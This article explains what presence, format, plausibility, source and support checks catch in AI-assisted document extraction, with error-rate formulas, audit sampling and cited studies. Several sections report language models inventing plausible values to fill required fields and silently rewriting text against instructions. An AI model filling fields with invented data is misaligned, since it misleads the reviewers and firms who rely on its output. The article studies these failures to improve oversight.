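# Checks that confirm presence, not correctness, in AI-assisted document work

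## What a presence check tests and what it leaves untested

Organisations now use AI systems to read forms and invoices, draft clinical notes, prepare court filings and carry out longer document tasks with little help. The systems make mistakes, so a person or software checks the results. Often this is only a presence check, which establishes that something exists, such as a value in a field, a file in a folder or a cited case in a database. Presence checks are useful because missing items are real faults and easy to find.

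A presence check can find an omission, at least when there is a field for the missing item, but it cannot find a filled-in error, meaning a well-formed value that is wrong.

### One invoice, from scan to payment

In an invented example, a caterer bills a firm €1,310.00, and a clerk there scans the paper invoice. Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts the scanned image into characters, usually with a score for each word that reflects how cleanly the shapes matched. A crease runs through the total, and the software reads it as 7,310.00.

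In the next step, extraction, a language model sorts the text into named fields. A schema lists the fields, the type of each and sometimes the values it may take. The firm's schema has five fields: supplier, invoice number, date, currency and total. The model copies 7,310.00 into the total field, which is correct given the text it received.

Then the automatic rules run. All five fields have values, and the total is a number with two decimal places. It is above zero, below the €10,000 threshold for a director's approval, and within the range of the caterer's earlier bills. UiPath's *Data Extraction Validation overview*, a guide from a document software vendor, suggests a stricter rule, that the line items should add up to the total. This rule would have caught the error if the firm had extracted line items.

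The extraction also carries a confidence score, a number that indicates how far to trust the value. Software often derives it from the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of text it wrote. The score here is 0.98 because the model was copying clean characters, and the OCR score is also high because the creased 1 looks like a 7. Google Cloud's *Human-in-the-Loop Overview* describes confidence thresholds as a way to limit the number of documents that go to human reviewers. This firm instead sends every invoice to a review screen, where blanks and low scores appear in red. Nothing on this invoice is red, and the clerk presses "confirm" without opening the tab that holds the scan. A manager then adds a sign-off, a recorded statement that a person has reviewed or approved the document, and the firm overpays by €6,000.

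The high confidence score is realistic. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) tested such scores on fields that GPT-4o had extracted from real invoices. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of right values from wrong ones, the model's token probabilities scored 0.705, its own confidence ratings 0.692, and agreement across five extraction runs 0.744. With a confidence cut-off of 0.5, all three methods accepted nearly every value. Kumar's explanation is that these scores measure confidence in the generated text, while many errors begin earlier, in a blurred page or OCR noise. A classifier that added OCR quality, image sharpness and a second reading with a different prompt scored 0.928, and 99.1% of the values in its top band were right. The figures are rough because the test covered only 267 fields and GPT-4o is an old model. But the explanation doesn't depend on the model,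 because a score computed only from misread text cannot reveal the misreading.

### Five checks in order

The errors a check can find depend on what it compares a value with. Five kinds of comparison cover most document work, ranging roughly from least to most effort.

A presence check tests only whether a value is blank, so it accepts both 7,310 and 1,310, whichever is correct. *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026) describes a project that used a language model to fill 53 standard fields from abstracts of sarcoma case reports. The software required numeric answers to be non-empty but did not test whether they were numbers. A presence check also accepts placeholders unless someone writes a rule against them, so TDWG's *Glossary and Controlled Vocabularies*, part of a standard for biodiversity records, treats "UNKNOWN", "N/A" and a 0 or −1 standing in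 for a number as missing data. Nor can the check detect that information was left out if the schema has no field for it. If the caterer had written "deduct €200 for late delivery" at the foot of the page, the five-field schema would have had nowhere to put it.

A format check tests whether something has the right type or structure, such as a valid date, a number, or a file that fits its schema. Any wrong value of the right type passes. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts the legal questions from court judgments into structured files, tests each file against a schema that specifies the required fields and their allowed values. On longer judgments, a single prompt still produced outputs that were too short and missed issues, so the researchers had to split the task. A schema can require at least one issue, but it doesn't specify how many a particular judgment contains.

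Software often sends a failed answer back to the model with the error message. The sarcoma project allowed up to three attempts for each field, and *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026), which collects solar-cell data from research papers, allows up to three retries. A retry fixes the form of the answer, but the error message adds no information about the document, so a value that passes on the last attempt has passed the same weak test as one that passed on the first.

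Range limits and comparisons between fields test more than presence. A plausibility check would have stopped a total of €731,000, and the sum rule would have stopped 7,310 if the line items had been read correctly. Range limits still miss errors within the range, and comparisons miss errors that agree with each other. If the invoice has a single line and the model fills in its amount from the misread total, the sum matches. Voting among models has the same weakness. *MADP* (2026), a document-processing design that can run several models in parallel, raises the confidence of a value when the models agree on it and flags disagreements for a person. If the models all receive the same OCR text, they will probably agree on 7,310.

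A source check compares the value with the document, image or recording it came from. It would have found the caterer's error, whatever its size, as long as the value was compared with the scan and not the OCR text. One test in Kumar's classifier checks whether the extracted value appears anywhere in the OCR text. This helps catch invented values, but 7,310.00 does appear there, so it would pass. Similarly, the sarcoma project required every non-empty answer to come with a passage that occurred in the abstract. A program can confirm that the passage is there without confirming that the answer follows from it.

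Even a thorough source check doesn't test whether the source itself is correct. *Beyond Blind Trust in Hospital Data Warehouses* describes a large-scale check that compares records in a hospital's data warehouse with those in the hospital's information system and reports the percentage that agree. If a doctor typed a wrong diagnosis into the hospital system, the records would still match, just as the caterer's total would match even if the caterer had billed for meals that never arrived.

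A support check means reading a cited source to see whether it backs the claim attached to it. A total alone cites nothing, but a note beside it might cite a source, such as "price increase permitted by clause 4". Clause 4 may exist and be quoted exactly, yet cover only weekend deliveries. *DOSSIER*, by Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, describes a clinical system that tests a physician's particular claim about a patient against tables in the health record. A support check cannot reveal that the cited source is wrong, or that an uncited source contradicts it.

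The same order applies to other documents. The examples in the table are invented. One is a file from an agent, which is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps and produces files or takes actions.

| Check | Clinical note | Legal citation | Agent's finished spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The medication section has text in it | The cited case exists | The file is in the folder |
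| Format | The dose is a number with a unit | Volume, reporter and page follow the usual pattern | The file opens and has the required columns |
| Plausibility | The dose is in the usual range for the drug | The court and year fit the reporter | The monthly figures add up to the annual total |
| Source | The dose matches the recording of the visit | The quotation matches the opinion | The figures match the ledger |
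| Support | The readings in the record back "blood pressure well controlled" | The opinion backs the proposition | The ledger entries back the stated reason for the fall in sales |
| Error that survives all five | The patient misremembered the dose | A later court overruled the case | The ledger has a wrong entry |

An agent that opened last year's ledger by mistake would produce a file that passes the top three rows without difficulty.

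### The established terms for data quality

Researchers who reuse hospital records for studies faced this problem before it arose with language models, and they have names for it. Weiskopf and Weng's 2013 systematic review is a common starting point. *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records* summarises the review's five dimensions of data quality as completeness, correctness, concordance (whether data elements agree with one another), plausibility and currency (whether the data are up to date).

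*A Harmonized Data Quality Assessment Terminology and Framework* (Kahn, Callahan, Barnard and colleagues, 2016) reduced the many terms for data quality to three categories. Conformance is whether data keep to the specified format, completeness is whether values are there, and plausibility is whether they are believable. *Developing Standards for Improving Measurement and Reporting of Data Quality*, the final report of the project that produced the framework, states that completeness concerns the absence of data "without regard to the believability of those values". The three categories correspond fairly well to the format, presence and plausibility checks above. They do not include correctness, which is whether the record is true. *Electronic Health Record Data Quality and Performance Assessments*, a later scoping review, treats correctness separately from these three, under data performance.

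The framework also distinguishes verification from validation. Schuemie, Huser and Blacketer explain in *Data Quality* that verification relies on expectations available within the local system, whereas validation compares the data with an external benchmark. Every automatic rule in the invoice story was a verification check. Marsolo, Richesson and colleagues report in *Data Quality Measures* that the "vast majority" of existing checks are of this kind, partly because a gold standard is hard to find. *A Comparison of Data Quality Assessment Checks in Six Data Sharing Networks* sorted 11,026 checks and found that about half tested plausibility at a single point in time, 18% tested the format of values and 13% tested completeness at a single point in time. The researchers left validation checks out of the sorting because the networks had supplied so few. The project's final report adds that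 validation checks are much harder to perform.

A large number of passes can come from a small number of distinct checks. Marsolo and colleagues give the example of PCORnet, an American research network, whose 38 checks become more than 1,400 when staff apply them to each table and field. A field can also pass when some of its records break the rule. In a sample of results from Schuemie and colleagues, 9% of the records in one drug field break the rule, but the field passes because the threshold is 10%. *Migrating longitudinal African mental health data* reports a 98% pass rate over thousands of checks, with 100% for completeness and plausibility. This is decent evidence that the move to a new database left no required field empty and no date out of order, but a record with a diagnosis that was wrong from the start would also pass.

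The terms for these checks are also used inconsistently. *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records* calculates "correctness" as the percentage of values within the normal range. This is a plausibility check, since a wrong reading inside the range counts as correct. *Building a Foundation for High-Quality Health Data*, a study of Belgian hospitals, defines nine dimensions, including correctness, but assesses completeness and consistency because the literature uses those two most. The meaning of "validation" varies even more. Kahn and colleagues use it for comparison with an outside standard, UiPath uses it for human review, and in the sarcoma project an answer passed validation when it met the software's rules. A report that a dataset has "passed validation" could refer to any of these.

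### Why language models make the old warning signs rarer

Older extraction software tended to fail visibly. When it could not find the total, it left a blank or returned something like "l,3lO.OO", and a presence or format check caught both. A language model usually supplies a tidy value. Kumar attributes this to "completion pressure", meaning that a prompt that asks for one field at a time produces an answer whether or not the field is clearly in the document. The solar-cell project warns that models can "invent plausible-looking numbers". *The impact of fine tuning in LLaMA on hallucinations* (2025) tested this by giving two LLaMA-2 models, now several generations old, passages from court judgments that did not contain the items requested. The smaller model did very badly and the larger one did much better, but no confidence threshold reliably identified the wrong extractions.

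The design of the schema can add to the pressure. OpenAI's guide *Structured Outputs* covers a feature that makes a model's answer fit a schema, and lists data extraction among its uses. When the feature launched in August 2024, Willison noted in *OpenAI structured outputs* that developers had to list every key as required. To work around this, an answer in the forum thread *Need Help with Conditional Optional Fields in OpenAI JSON Schema* recommends letting a field hold either its normal type or null, which explicitly marks it as empty. If a developer forgets to allow null, the model has no honest way to report a blank.

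In the April 2026 forum thread *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a developer reported that GPT-5.2 returned an invoice full of fabricated values when given an invoice schema, empty or meaningless input, and an instruction to leave fields at their defaults if there was nothing to extract. The developer could not reproduce this by calling the model directly, outside OpenAI's test page, so this is a single odd case and doesn't show how often the problem occurs. A reply in the thread pointed out that fitting the schema does not prove the values were in the input, and suggested nullable fields plus a status field for "insufficient information".

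A presence check can make matters worse here, because it rejects a correct null and accepts an invented value. Two 2026 benchmarks, both called ExtractBench, score these cases the opposite way. February's *ExtractBench* (2026) separates omission, where the output lacks a value the document has, from hallucination, where the output supplies a value the document lacks, because the two carry different risks downstream. July's *ExtractBench* (2026) gives credit for a null where the document is blank and counts an invented value as a miss in both the share of returned values that are right and the share of expected values found. Kumar ranks a silently wrong extraction as more dangerous than a visibly absent one, which seems right for both payments and medical records, since a blank at least gets somebody to look.

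### A check nobody designed, and a check nobody really did

The clerk may have chosen "confirm" because the firm had asked her only to clear the red fields. In that case, no step in the process tested correctness. The error would have gone through however carefully she worked, so a course on vigilance would not prevent it. The firm would need to put the scan next to the total and ask her to compare them.

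Suppose instead that the procedure required a source check, comparing each total with the scan, and she performed it only in form. One common cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny. After several hundred invoices on which the total matched, opening the tab feels like wasted effort. Workload also discourages checking, and the tools may too. Google Cloud's list of features for its review product includes interface cues that reduce handling time per document. Faster review is a reasonable selling point, but the quickest way to handle a filled field is to leave it alone. A better screen may help a little in this case, though the firm would first have to find out whether its reviewers look at the scans.

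The log shows the same name, time and word "confirmed" whether or not the reviewer compared the values with the page. UiPath's guide states that human review "ensures that the structured data now available is 100% correct". That could be true only if the reviewer compared every value and made no mistakes.

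## How to calculate what a check catches

Three rates determine how many errors a check leaves. The error rate e is the share of values that are wrong before the check. The detection rate d is the share of those wrong values that the check finds. The false-correction rate f is the share of right values that the check makes wrong, as when a reviewer swaps the day and month in a correct date.

A batch of N values contains eN errors. The check finds a share d of them, so eN(1 − d) get through. The other (1 − e)N values were right, and the check spoils a share f of them, which adds (1 − e)Nf new errors. Dividing the total by N gives the residual error rate, the share of values still wrong after checking:

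residual error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

This assumes that whoever finds an error replaces it with the right value. If one repair in ten goes wrong, d becomes 0.9d.

The calculation needs to include f, because right values usually far outnumber wrong ones and even a small f can do a lot of damage. A check does net harm once f exceeds ed/(1 − e). With e at 5% and d at 60%, that point is about 3.2%. With e at 0.5%, it is only 0.3%, so reviewers of very good output can do net harm by making very few mistakes. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, wants firms to count correct values that reviewers changed needlessly, alongside errors corrected, errors accepted and unclear cases passed on. Even a queue of doubtful cases can contain more right answers than wrong ones, so f matters there too. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) looks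 at which of a sentiment classifier's answers are worth revisiting. Among the least confident tenth, 42% were wrong in one dataset and 34% in another.

### Ten thousand fields

In an invented example, a language model extracts 10,000 fields from scanned forms and gets 500 wrong, so the error rate e is 5%. It leaves 50 of the 500 blank, although the forms have values for them. The other 450 are filled-in errors.

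A presence check flags the 50 blanks, and a clerk types in the right values. The system now correctly reports 100% completion, but 4.5% of the fields are still wrong. A plausibility check then flags 45 more errors, which the clerk also corrects. Finally, reviewers run a source check with a detection rate of 60%.

| Stage | Errors found | Errors left | Fields still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | – | 500 | 5.00% |
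| Presence check | 50 | 450 | 4.50% |
| Plausibility check | 45 | 405 | 4.05% |
| Source check | 243 | 162 | 1.62% |

Together the checks find 338 of the 500 errors, a detection rate of 67.6%. The source check finds most of the 338. The presence check finds every blank but no filled-in errors, so its overall detection rate is 10%.

Some of the assumptions in this calculation are generous. It assumes that the clerk copies the missing values from the forms. If the clerk guessed instead, completion would still reach 100%, but as many as 500 fields could still be wrong at that point. It also assumes that every blank is an omission, though people often leave fields on real forms empty for good reason. Finally, it assumes that the forms are right, that the reviewers compare all 10,000 fields with the scans, and that their 60% applies to the 405 errors that the earlier checks left.

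The example also sets f at zero. If the reviewers wrongly changed 0.5% of the 9,595 correct values, they would add 48 errors, and the batch would end with 210 wrong fields, or 2.1%.

The calculation also gives a wrong bank account number the same weight as a misspelt street name. Lonkar proves that a weighted average of scores can rank a system above another even when the higher-ranked system does worse on a critical field, and therefore proposes a separate limit for each kind of critical error. The same formula works for a single critical field if e, d and f are measured on that field alone.

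### Why approval and edit rates cannot reveal d

A firm that has never measured d usually still knows its edit rate, the share of values that reviewers changed, and its approval rate, the share they left alone. In the terms above, the edit rate is ed + (1 − e)f. Because e, d and f are all unknown, the firm can't calculate d from the edit rate alone.

Suppose reviewers edit 3% of values. If e is 3% and d is 100%, they have fixed every error. If e is 10% and d is 30%, they make the same number of edits but leave 7% of the values wrong. Or the model may have made no errors, and the reviewers introduced errors into 3% of the values. The approval rate is 97% in all three cases. A falling edit rate is also ambiguous, since it could come from a better model or from tired reviewers.

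If the firm knows d and f from some other measurement, it can turn the formula round:

e = (edit rate − f) / (d − f)

Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. A grader only accepts or rejects, so f becomes its false-alarm rate. In one of the paper's examples, the grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its raw approval rate is too high for any system whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for any system above that. Correcting the rate requires measuring both of the grader's error rates on a sample of answers that people have labeled.

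The correction divides by d − f, so when the checker is weak, small errors in d or f can change the result a lot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a mismatch between the labelled sample and the real work can then produce severely amplified bias. With the same 3% edit rate and f at zero, a firm that believes d is 30% when it is 20% will estimate e at 10% instead of 15%. The same ten-point mistake with a stronger checker, believing d is 90% when it is 80%, only lowers the estimate from 3.75% to 3.3%.

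The formula doesn't work for a checker that flags nothing, because there are no flags to scale up. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe an automatic quality gate on a food-ordering agent that flagged none of 100 test conversations, although people confirmed 23 defects in them. With a flag rate of zero, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the gate's detection rate.

### Planted errors

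The direct way to measure d is to plant known errors in a batch and count how many the reviewers find. If they find 30 of 50, the estimate is 60%. Because 50 is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of detection rates compatible with the result, is wide. It runs from about 46% to 72% by the Wilson method, which NIST describes in its statistics handbook. In the 10,000-field example, the source check could therefore have left from about 110 to 220 errors. Finding 300 of 500 would narrow the interval to about 56% to 64%.

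Software testers have long planted defects in programs to estimate how many real ones remain. In an example from *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking* (1997), testers find 31 of 50 planted defects and 600 real ones. If they found the same share of both kinds, the program had about 967 real defects, and about 367 remain. By the same reasoning, if reviewers catch 60% of the real errors in a document and correct 243, it had 405 to begin with.

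These calculations depend on planted errors being as hard to find as real ones. Almost any reviewer would catch a planted total of 0.00 on a catering bill, so errors like that would make reviewers seem more accurate than they are. The article recommends planting errors across the full range of functions and severity. In document work, the model's own past mistakes are the obvious source, such as a creased 1 that it misread as a 7. Firms can measure f in the same exercise by including values they know to be right and counting how many the reviewers change.

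Someone also has to remove the planted errors, and the article lists forgetting to do so as a common problem. A planted error left in a live invoice becomes a wrong payment, so the firm should keep a list of the original values and restore them before sending anything out.

### Two independent reviewers

Capture-recapture needs no planted errors. Biologists devised it to count animals. They marked the animals in one catch, then counted how many marked animals turned up in the next. To count errors, two reviewers check the same batch without seeing each other's work. Suppose one finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 40 of the second's 50, which suggests a detection rate of 80%. The first reviewer's 60 errors would then be 80% of the total, so the total would be 75. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, here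 60 × 50 / 40. The reviewers have found 70 different errors between them, so about 5 remain unseen.

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* applies this formula to two lists of deaths and gives the conditions for using it. For document review, the conditions are that one reviewer finding an error does not change the other's chance of finding it, that someone matches the two lists correctly, that the batch stays the same between reviews, and that all errors are equally easy to find. If the second reviewer receives a copy that the first has already corrected, the two lists cannot overlap and the method fails.

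The formula requires all errors to be equally hard to find, which is rarely the case. Suppose the batch contains 30 more errors, all believable amounts that both reviewers miss. The counts are still 60, 50 and 40, and the estimate is still 75, but the true total is 105. That leaves 35 errors unseen and makes the first reviewer's detection rate 57%. The same problem arises with real annotators. The two who labelled 80 conversations for Zhang and colleagues marked 15 and 9 as defective, with 8 in common. The formula gives about 17, one more than the 16 they marked between them, but it would give 17 even if both had missed another ten.

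This bias makes the estimate too low when a case on one list is more likely to be on the other, as *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains. Testing for such dependence requires at least one source beyond those being tested, so the review recommends using three or more. More elaborate formulas help only partly. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* tested five estimators in eight simulated scenarios, and none was unbiased in all eight. In document review, where believable errors are the main worry, it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum.

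### Random audits of accepted values

An audit measures the residual error rate directly. Someone draws values at random from those the process has accepted and compares each one carefully with its source.

An auditor who draws 300 values and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If the true rate is p, the chance of drawing 300 correct values in a row is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The "rule of three" approximates this bound as 3/n, where n is the number of values checked. ASTM (2023) publishes a standard practice for setting such bounds when a sample shows no defects. Lonkar calculates that lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 2,995 values without a single error.

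After all three checks in the 10,000-field example, 1.62% of the fields are still wrong. An audit of 300 fields would find about five errors and has less than a 1% chance of finding none. An audit of 50 would find none 44% of the time, and the firm might well conclude that the batch is clean. The firm can also use an audit to estimate d, the detection rate. If 1,000 randomly chosen final values include 16 errors, about 160 remain in the whole batch. The source check corrected 243 errors, so its detection rate was about 243/(243 + 160), or 60%.

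The calculation assumes that the values are independent draws. Lonkar warns that values from invoices built on one supplier's template are not independent, because a model that misreads a layout once will probably misread it every time. Three hundred fields from three suppliers are therefore much weaker evidence than 300 fields from 300 suppliers. The auditor can also miss errors. If the auditor catches only 60% of them, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 1.7% instead of 1%.

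### What happens above the confidence threshold

Many systems send only values with confidence scores below a threshold to human reviewers and accept the rest automatically. The overall detection rate is then the share of errors that reach the review queue multiplied by the share of those that reviewers find.

Suppose the firm in the example replaces its full source check with this kind of routing. The 405 remaining errors are spread over 10,000 fields. The threshold sends 2,000 fields to reviewers, and these contain 250 of the errors. The reviewers find and correct 225 of them, or 90%. Nobody looks at the 8,000 accepted fields, which contain the other 155 errors. The overall detection rate is therefore 225/405, or 56%, and 180 errors remain. Even if the reviewers caught every error sent to them, 155 would remain, and the firm could not learn about the 155 from the queue's records.

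Medical researchers call the problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only when the result is above a threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, confirming only the positive results makes a test's sensitivity, its detection rate, look higher than it is. In document routing, the low-confidence values correspond to the men who get a biopsy.

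Errors above the confidence threshold are found only if somebody checks those scores too. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) includes a count of such errors because people had also graded every answer. Accepting every high-confidence AI score that had no warning flag would have let through 1,724 of 1,898 scores, and 87 of these differed from the human score by more than a point.

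*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, uses labelled data, meaning values whose correctness is already known, to set the threshold. The threshold is chosen to keep the error rate among accepted values within a set limit, with a statistical guarantee. The main results use a limit of 10%, which is higher than the 5% error rate the example batch had before anyone checked it. The method also relies on routine sample checks of automatically approved items to keep the labels up to date.

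Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, build spot checks into the routing. An auditor reviews everything below the threshold and a small random share of what is above it. If that share is 2%, each error a spot check finds represents about 50 errors above the threshold. Each such error raises the threshold sharply, which sends more values to review, while each error in the ordinary queue lowers it slightly. Over a long run with plenty of errors, the share of AI errors that nobody audits settles at the level the user chose. But the proof assumes that the auditor corrects every error in the values they review. With a target of 10% and an auditor who finds only 60% of those errors, about 46% of all AI errors would survive.

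AWS's *Use Amazon Augmented AI with Amazon Textract* lists triggers for human review that include a low confidence score, a missing form field and a random sample. The missing-field trigger is a presence check. AWS's documentation describes two versions of the random sample, one drawn from all forms regardless of confidence and the other only from values that already met the confidence condition for review. Only the sample from all forms can find errors among the values that the system would otherwise accept.

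The threshold also depends on costs. Lonkar shows that review is worth its cost when the probability that a value is right is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the error rate after review, c the cost of reviewing the value and L the loss from an error. If r is 2%, a review costs €1 and an error costs €200, the cut-off is 97.5%. If the error costs only €20, the cut-off drops to 93%, so a single threshold for every field makes little sense. The rule also requires a true probability, and the 0.98 on the caterer's misread total was not one.

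### Two checks with the same blind spot

If two checks each find 60% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 40% of 40%, or 16%, and find 84%. *Context Engineering* (2026) does the same calculation for two tools that each find 55% and gets about 80%. The calculation is correct only if an error that gets past the first check is no more likely than any other to get past the second.

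Now suppose that neither check can detect 30% of the errors, perhaps because both use the same faulty OCR text. Each check still catches 60% of all errors, which is about 86% of those it can detect. Together they catch 69%. If both checks catch exactly the same errors, the pair stays at 60%. If the second catches every error the first misses, the pair reaches 100%. Two rates of 60% are compatible with any of these results, so a firm has to test the pair together.

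The 10,000-field example also used multiplication, since 500 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 is 162. This was valid because each rate applied to the errors that the previous check had left. Suppose instead that the reviewers' 60% detection rate came from a trial on all 450 filled-in errors, where they found 270, including the 45 implausible ones. Once the plausibility check has removed those 45, the reviewers find only 225 of the remaining 405, or 56%, so 180 errors get through instead of 162.

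When one AI model checks another's work, it is doubtful that their errors are independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Forecasting is very different from reading invoices, but other studies also suggest that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models that were accurate or came from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A newer checking model may therefore find more errors but be less independent of the model it checks.

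A second model can still help. When Jin and colleagues added one from a different family to their scoring of real invoices, the share of fields they could accept at the 10% budget rose from around 40% to 49%. Giving the second checker the scan instead of the same extracted text would probably help more.

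## Measurements of AI output against its source: scans, extracted data and clinical notes

Researchers measure a system's error rate by comparing its output with a reference, usually a version prepared or corrected by hand. If they also sort the errors by kind, they can tell what share a presence, format or plausibility check could have found. They need a separate experiment to learn whether a reviewer would have caught the same errors.

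The reference used to check AI output can also be wrong. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, found major errors in the answer keys of every public structured-extraction dataset they studied, so they prepared four datasets with more reliable keys. In any study that scores AI output against an answer key, some of the "AI errors" may be mistakes made by the people who wrote the key.

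### Garbled text and believable text

Traditional OCR software recognises characters mainly by their shapes. If it misreads one letter, the result is usually a non-word, which a spelling check can flag. A spelling check cannot flag a misread digit in a number, because almost any string of digits is a possible number.

The best-known case of believable wrong digits involved a photocopier. In 2013 David Kriesel, a German computer scientist, documented a Xerox machine that changed the room areas on a building plan. Rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres all came out as 14.13. The cause was the machine's image compression, not OCR. To save space, it stored one picture of a character and reused it wherever another looked similar enough, and sometimes the match was wrong. The digits on the copy were crisp, but the error was noticeable because rooms of obviously different sizes had the same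 area. A source check against the scan would have passed because the scan itself was wrong, and an office that had thrown away the paper original would have had nothing better to check against.

Vision-language models, which take an image and generate text, can produce believable errors in words as well. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of these models and four traditional OCR systems on 175 pages from a Uruguayan archive, mostly typewritten reports from the military dictatorship of 1973–1985. The pages were noisy black-and-white scans of microfilm. They mainly measured the character error rate (CER), the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the correct text, divided by the length of the correct text.

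On the median page, the best vision-language model, Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode, had a character error rate (CER) of 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for DocTR, the best traditional system. DocTR had the lower mean CER, 10.23% compared with 11.17%, because Qwen did extremely badly on a few pages. Some models skipped large blocks of text. Others got stuck repeating the same fragment, often on pages with long rows of dots. A check that each page produced some text would miss these failures, but a word count or a search for repeated strings would probably find many of them.

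Believable errors are harder to find. Gardella and colleagues call an error a hallucination if the text is plausible but the image does not support it, such as a suitable word that is not on the page. Reading a damaged "e" as "c" is an ordinary misreading. Some models corrected the typists' spelling, though inconsistently, despite a prompt to preserve spelling and not to invent missing text. Qwen corrected "avejas" (bees, properly "abejas") but kept the misspelt "permamentes". Surya, a specialised model, kept more of the original spelling, but where the image was ambiguous it often produced an English word in a Spanish document.

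CER gives these errors very little weight. On an invented page of 2,000 characters, changing the year of an arrest from 1976 to 1978 adds 0.05 percentage points. A long word with five garbled letters adds 0.25 points, although any reader can see the error. On the median page, DocTR got about 6% of characters wrong but 25% of words, which suggests many words with one or two bad letters each. A spelling check would flag a lot of those. Qwen got only 5% of words wrong, leaving much less to correct, but a spelling check would probably find a smaller share of its errors. Gardella and colleagues describe the kinds of believable error without counting them, so that share is a guess.

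According to *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), common benchmarks such as DocVQA and OmniDocBench were not designed to distinguish a model that transcribes text as written from one that silently corrects it. The researchers therefore test models on images of deliberately altered text. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) introduces a benchmark of blurred and partly covered documents, including identity cards and prescriptions. On some of the prescriptions, the dosage units are legible but the frequency is not, and the model is supposed to rely only on what it can see. A plausibility check would accept a guess of "once daily" because that frequency is sensible for many drugs.

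### Missing, incomplete and incorrect items

In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (health economics and outcomes research), Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026) used AI to repeat a manual review of the economic burden of metastatic pancreatic cancer. The AI tool extracted items such as patient characteristics and costs from each article. A reviewer compared every item with the table from the manual review, and a senior colleague settled disagreements.

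On average, 72.93% of items were correct, 13.35% incorrect, 5.28% incomplete and 7.92% missing. Of the errors, which made up 26.55% of all items, about 50% were incorrect items, 20% incomplete and 30% missing. A presence check could have found only the missing items, because incorrect and incomplete items still have something in their fields.

The share of errors that a presence check could find varied a lot with the type of information. For patient characteristics, 32.68% of items were not correct, and more than half of those were missing. For costs, 34.19% of items were not correct, but most of those had a wrong value (25.37% of all cost items), so a presence check could have found at most about a quarter of the cost errors.

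Wang-Silvanto and colleagues also report that the model hallucinated no data. The wrong values presumably came from the articles, perhaps from the wrong table row or patient group. If so, a program that checked only whether each number appeared somewhere in the article would have passed most of them.

The same project used the presence of text alone to decide which articles were eligible. The software had no function for screening full articles, so the team asked it to find a passage for each eligibility criterion, such as the population and the study design. An article counted as eligible if the software returned something for every criterion. This rule accepted 17 of 85 articles, whereas the manual review had included 61. The rule could also have accepted ineligible articles, since a passage about the population might describe the wrong population.

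An older study had a similar mix of errors at a much lower rate. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* (Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues, 2025), two researchers separately asked GPT-4o 22 questions about each of 11 trials of exercise for preventing falls. They did this in May 2024, days after the model's release. Of the 484 answers, 447 were correct or satisfactory, 25 contained false information and 12 lacked some or all of the information requested. A presence check could have found at most 12 of the 37 bad answers (32%), and fewer if some of the 12 were partial answers.

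The model gave false information more often when the paper did not report the item. The researchers tried to prevent this by asking whether the trial collected the data before asking for details, but the model still made some up.

Repeating the extraction can reveal some errors. The two sessions received the same quality rating on 98.2% of items that the papers reported and on 77.2% of items that they did not. Disagreement between sessions is therefore a reason to check the paper, but agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because two false answers to the same question also received the same rating.

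### One default value, nineteen errors

Errors can also be concentrated in a single field. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) used a language model to draft records describing 111 papers about software security flaws, then checked the records against the papers. In 31 records from a second extraction program, they found that 19 of 372 values (5.1%) were wrong.

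All 19 errors were in the "provenance" field, which records whether people or AI wrote the code in a dataset. The program had filled in "mixed" by default, but the right answer was "human" for 15 of the records and "AI-generated" for four. Because "mixed" is an allowed value, presence and format checks would have found none of the errors, and a range check does not apply to a field with a fixed list of values.

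The average of 5.1% also doesn't show that all the errors were in one field, provenance, which was wrong in 19 of 31 records (61%). An audit of 20 random values would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of missing the fault. Counting how often each value occurred in each field would have been a quick way to notice that "mixed" was suspiciously common. Once the researchers had found the default, they could correct it throughout the collection, which is much easier than finding 19 unrelated mistakes.

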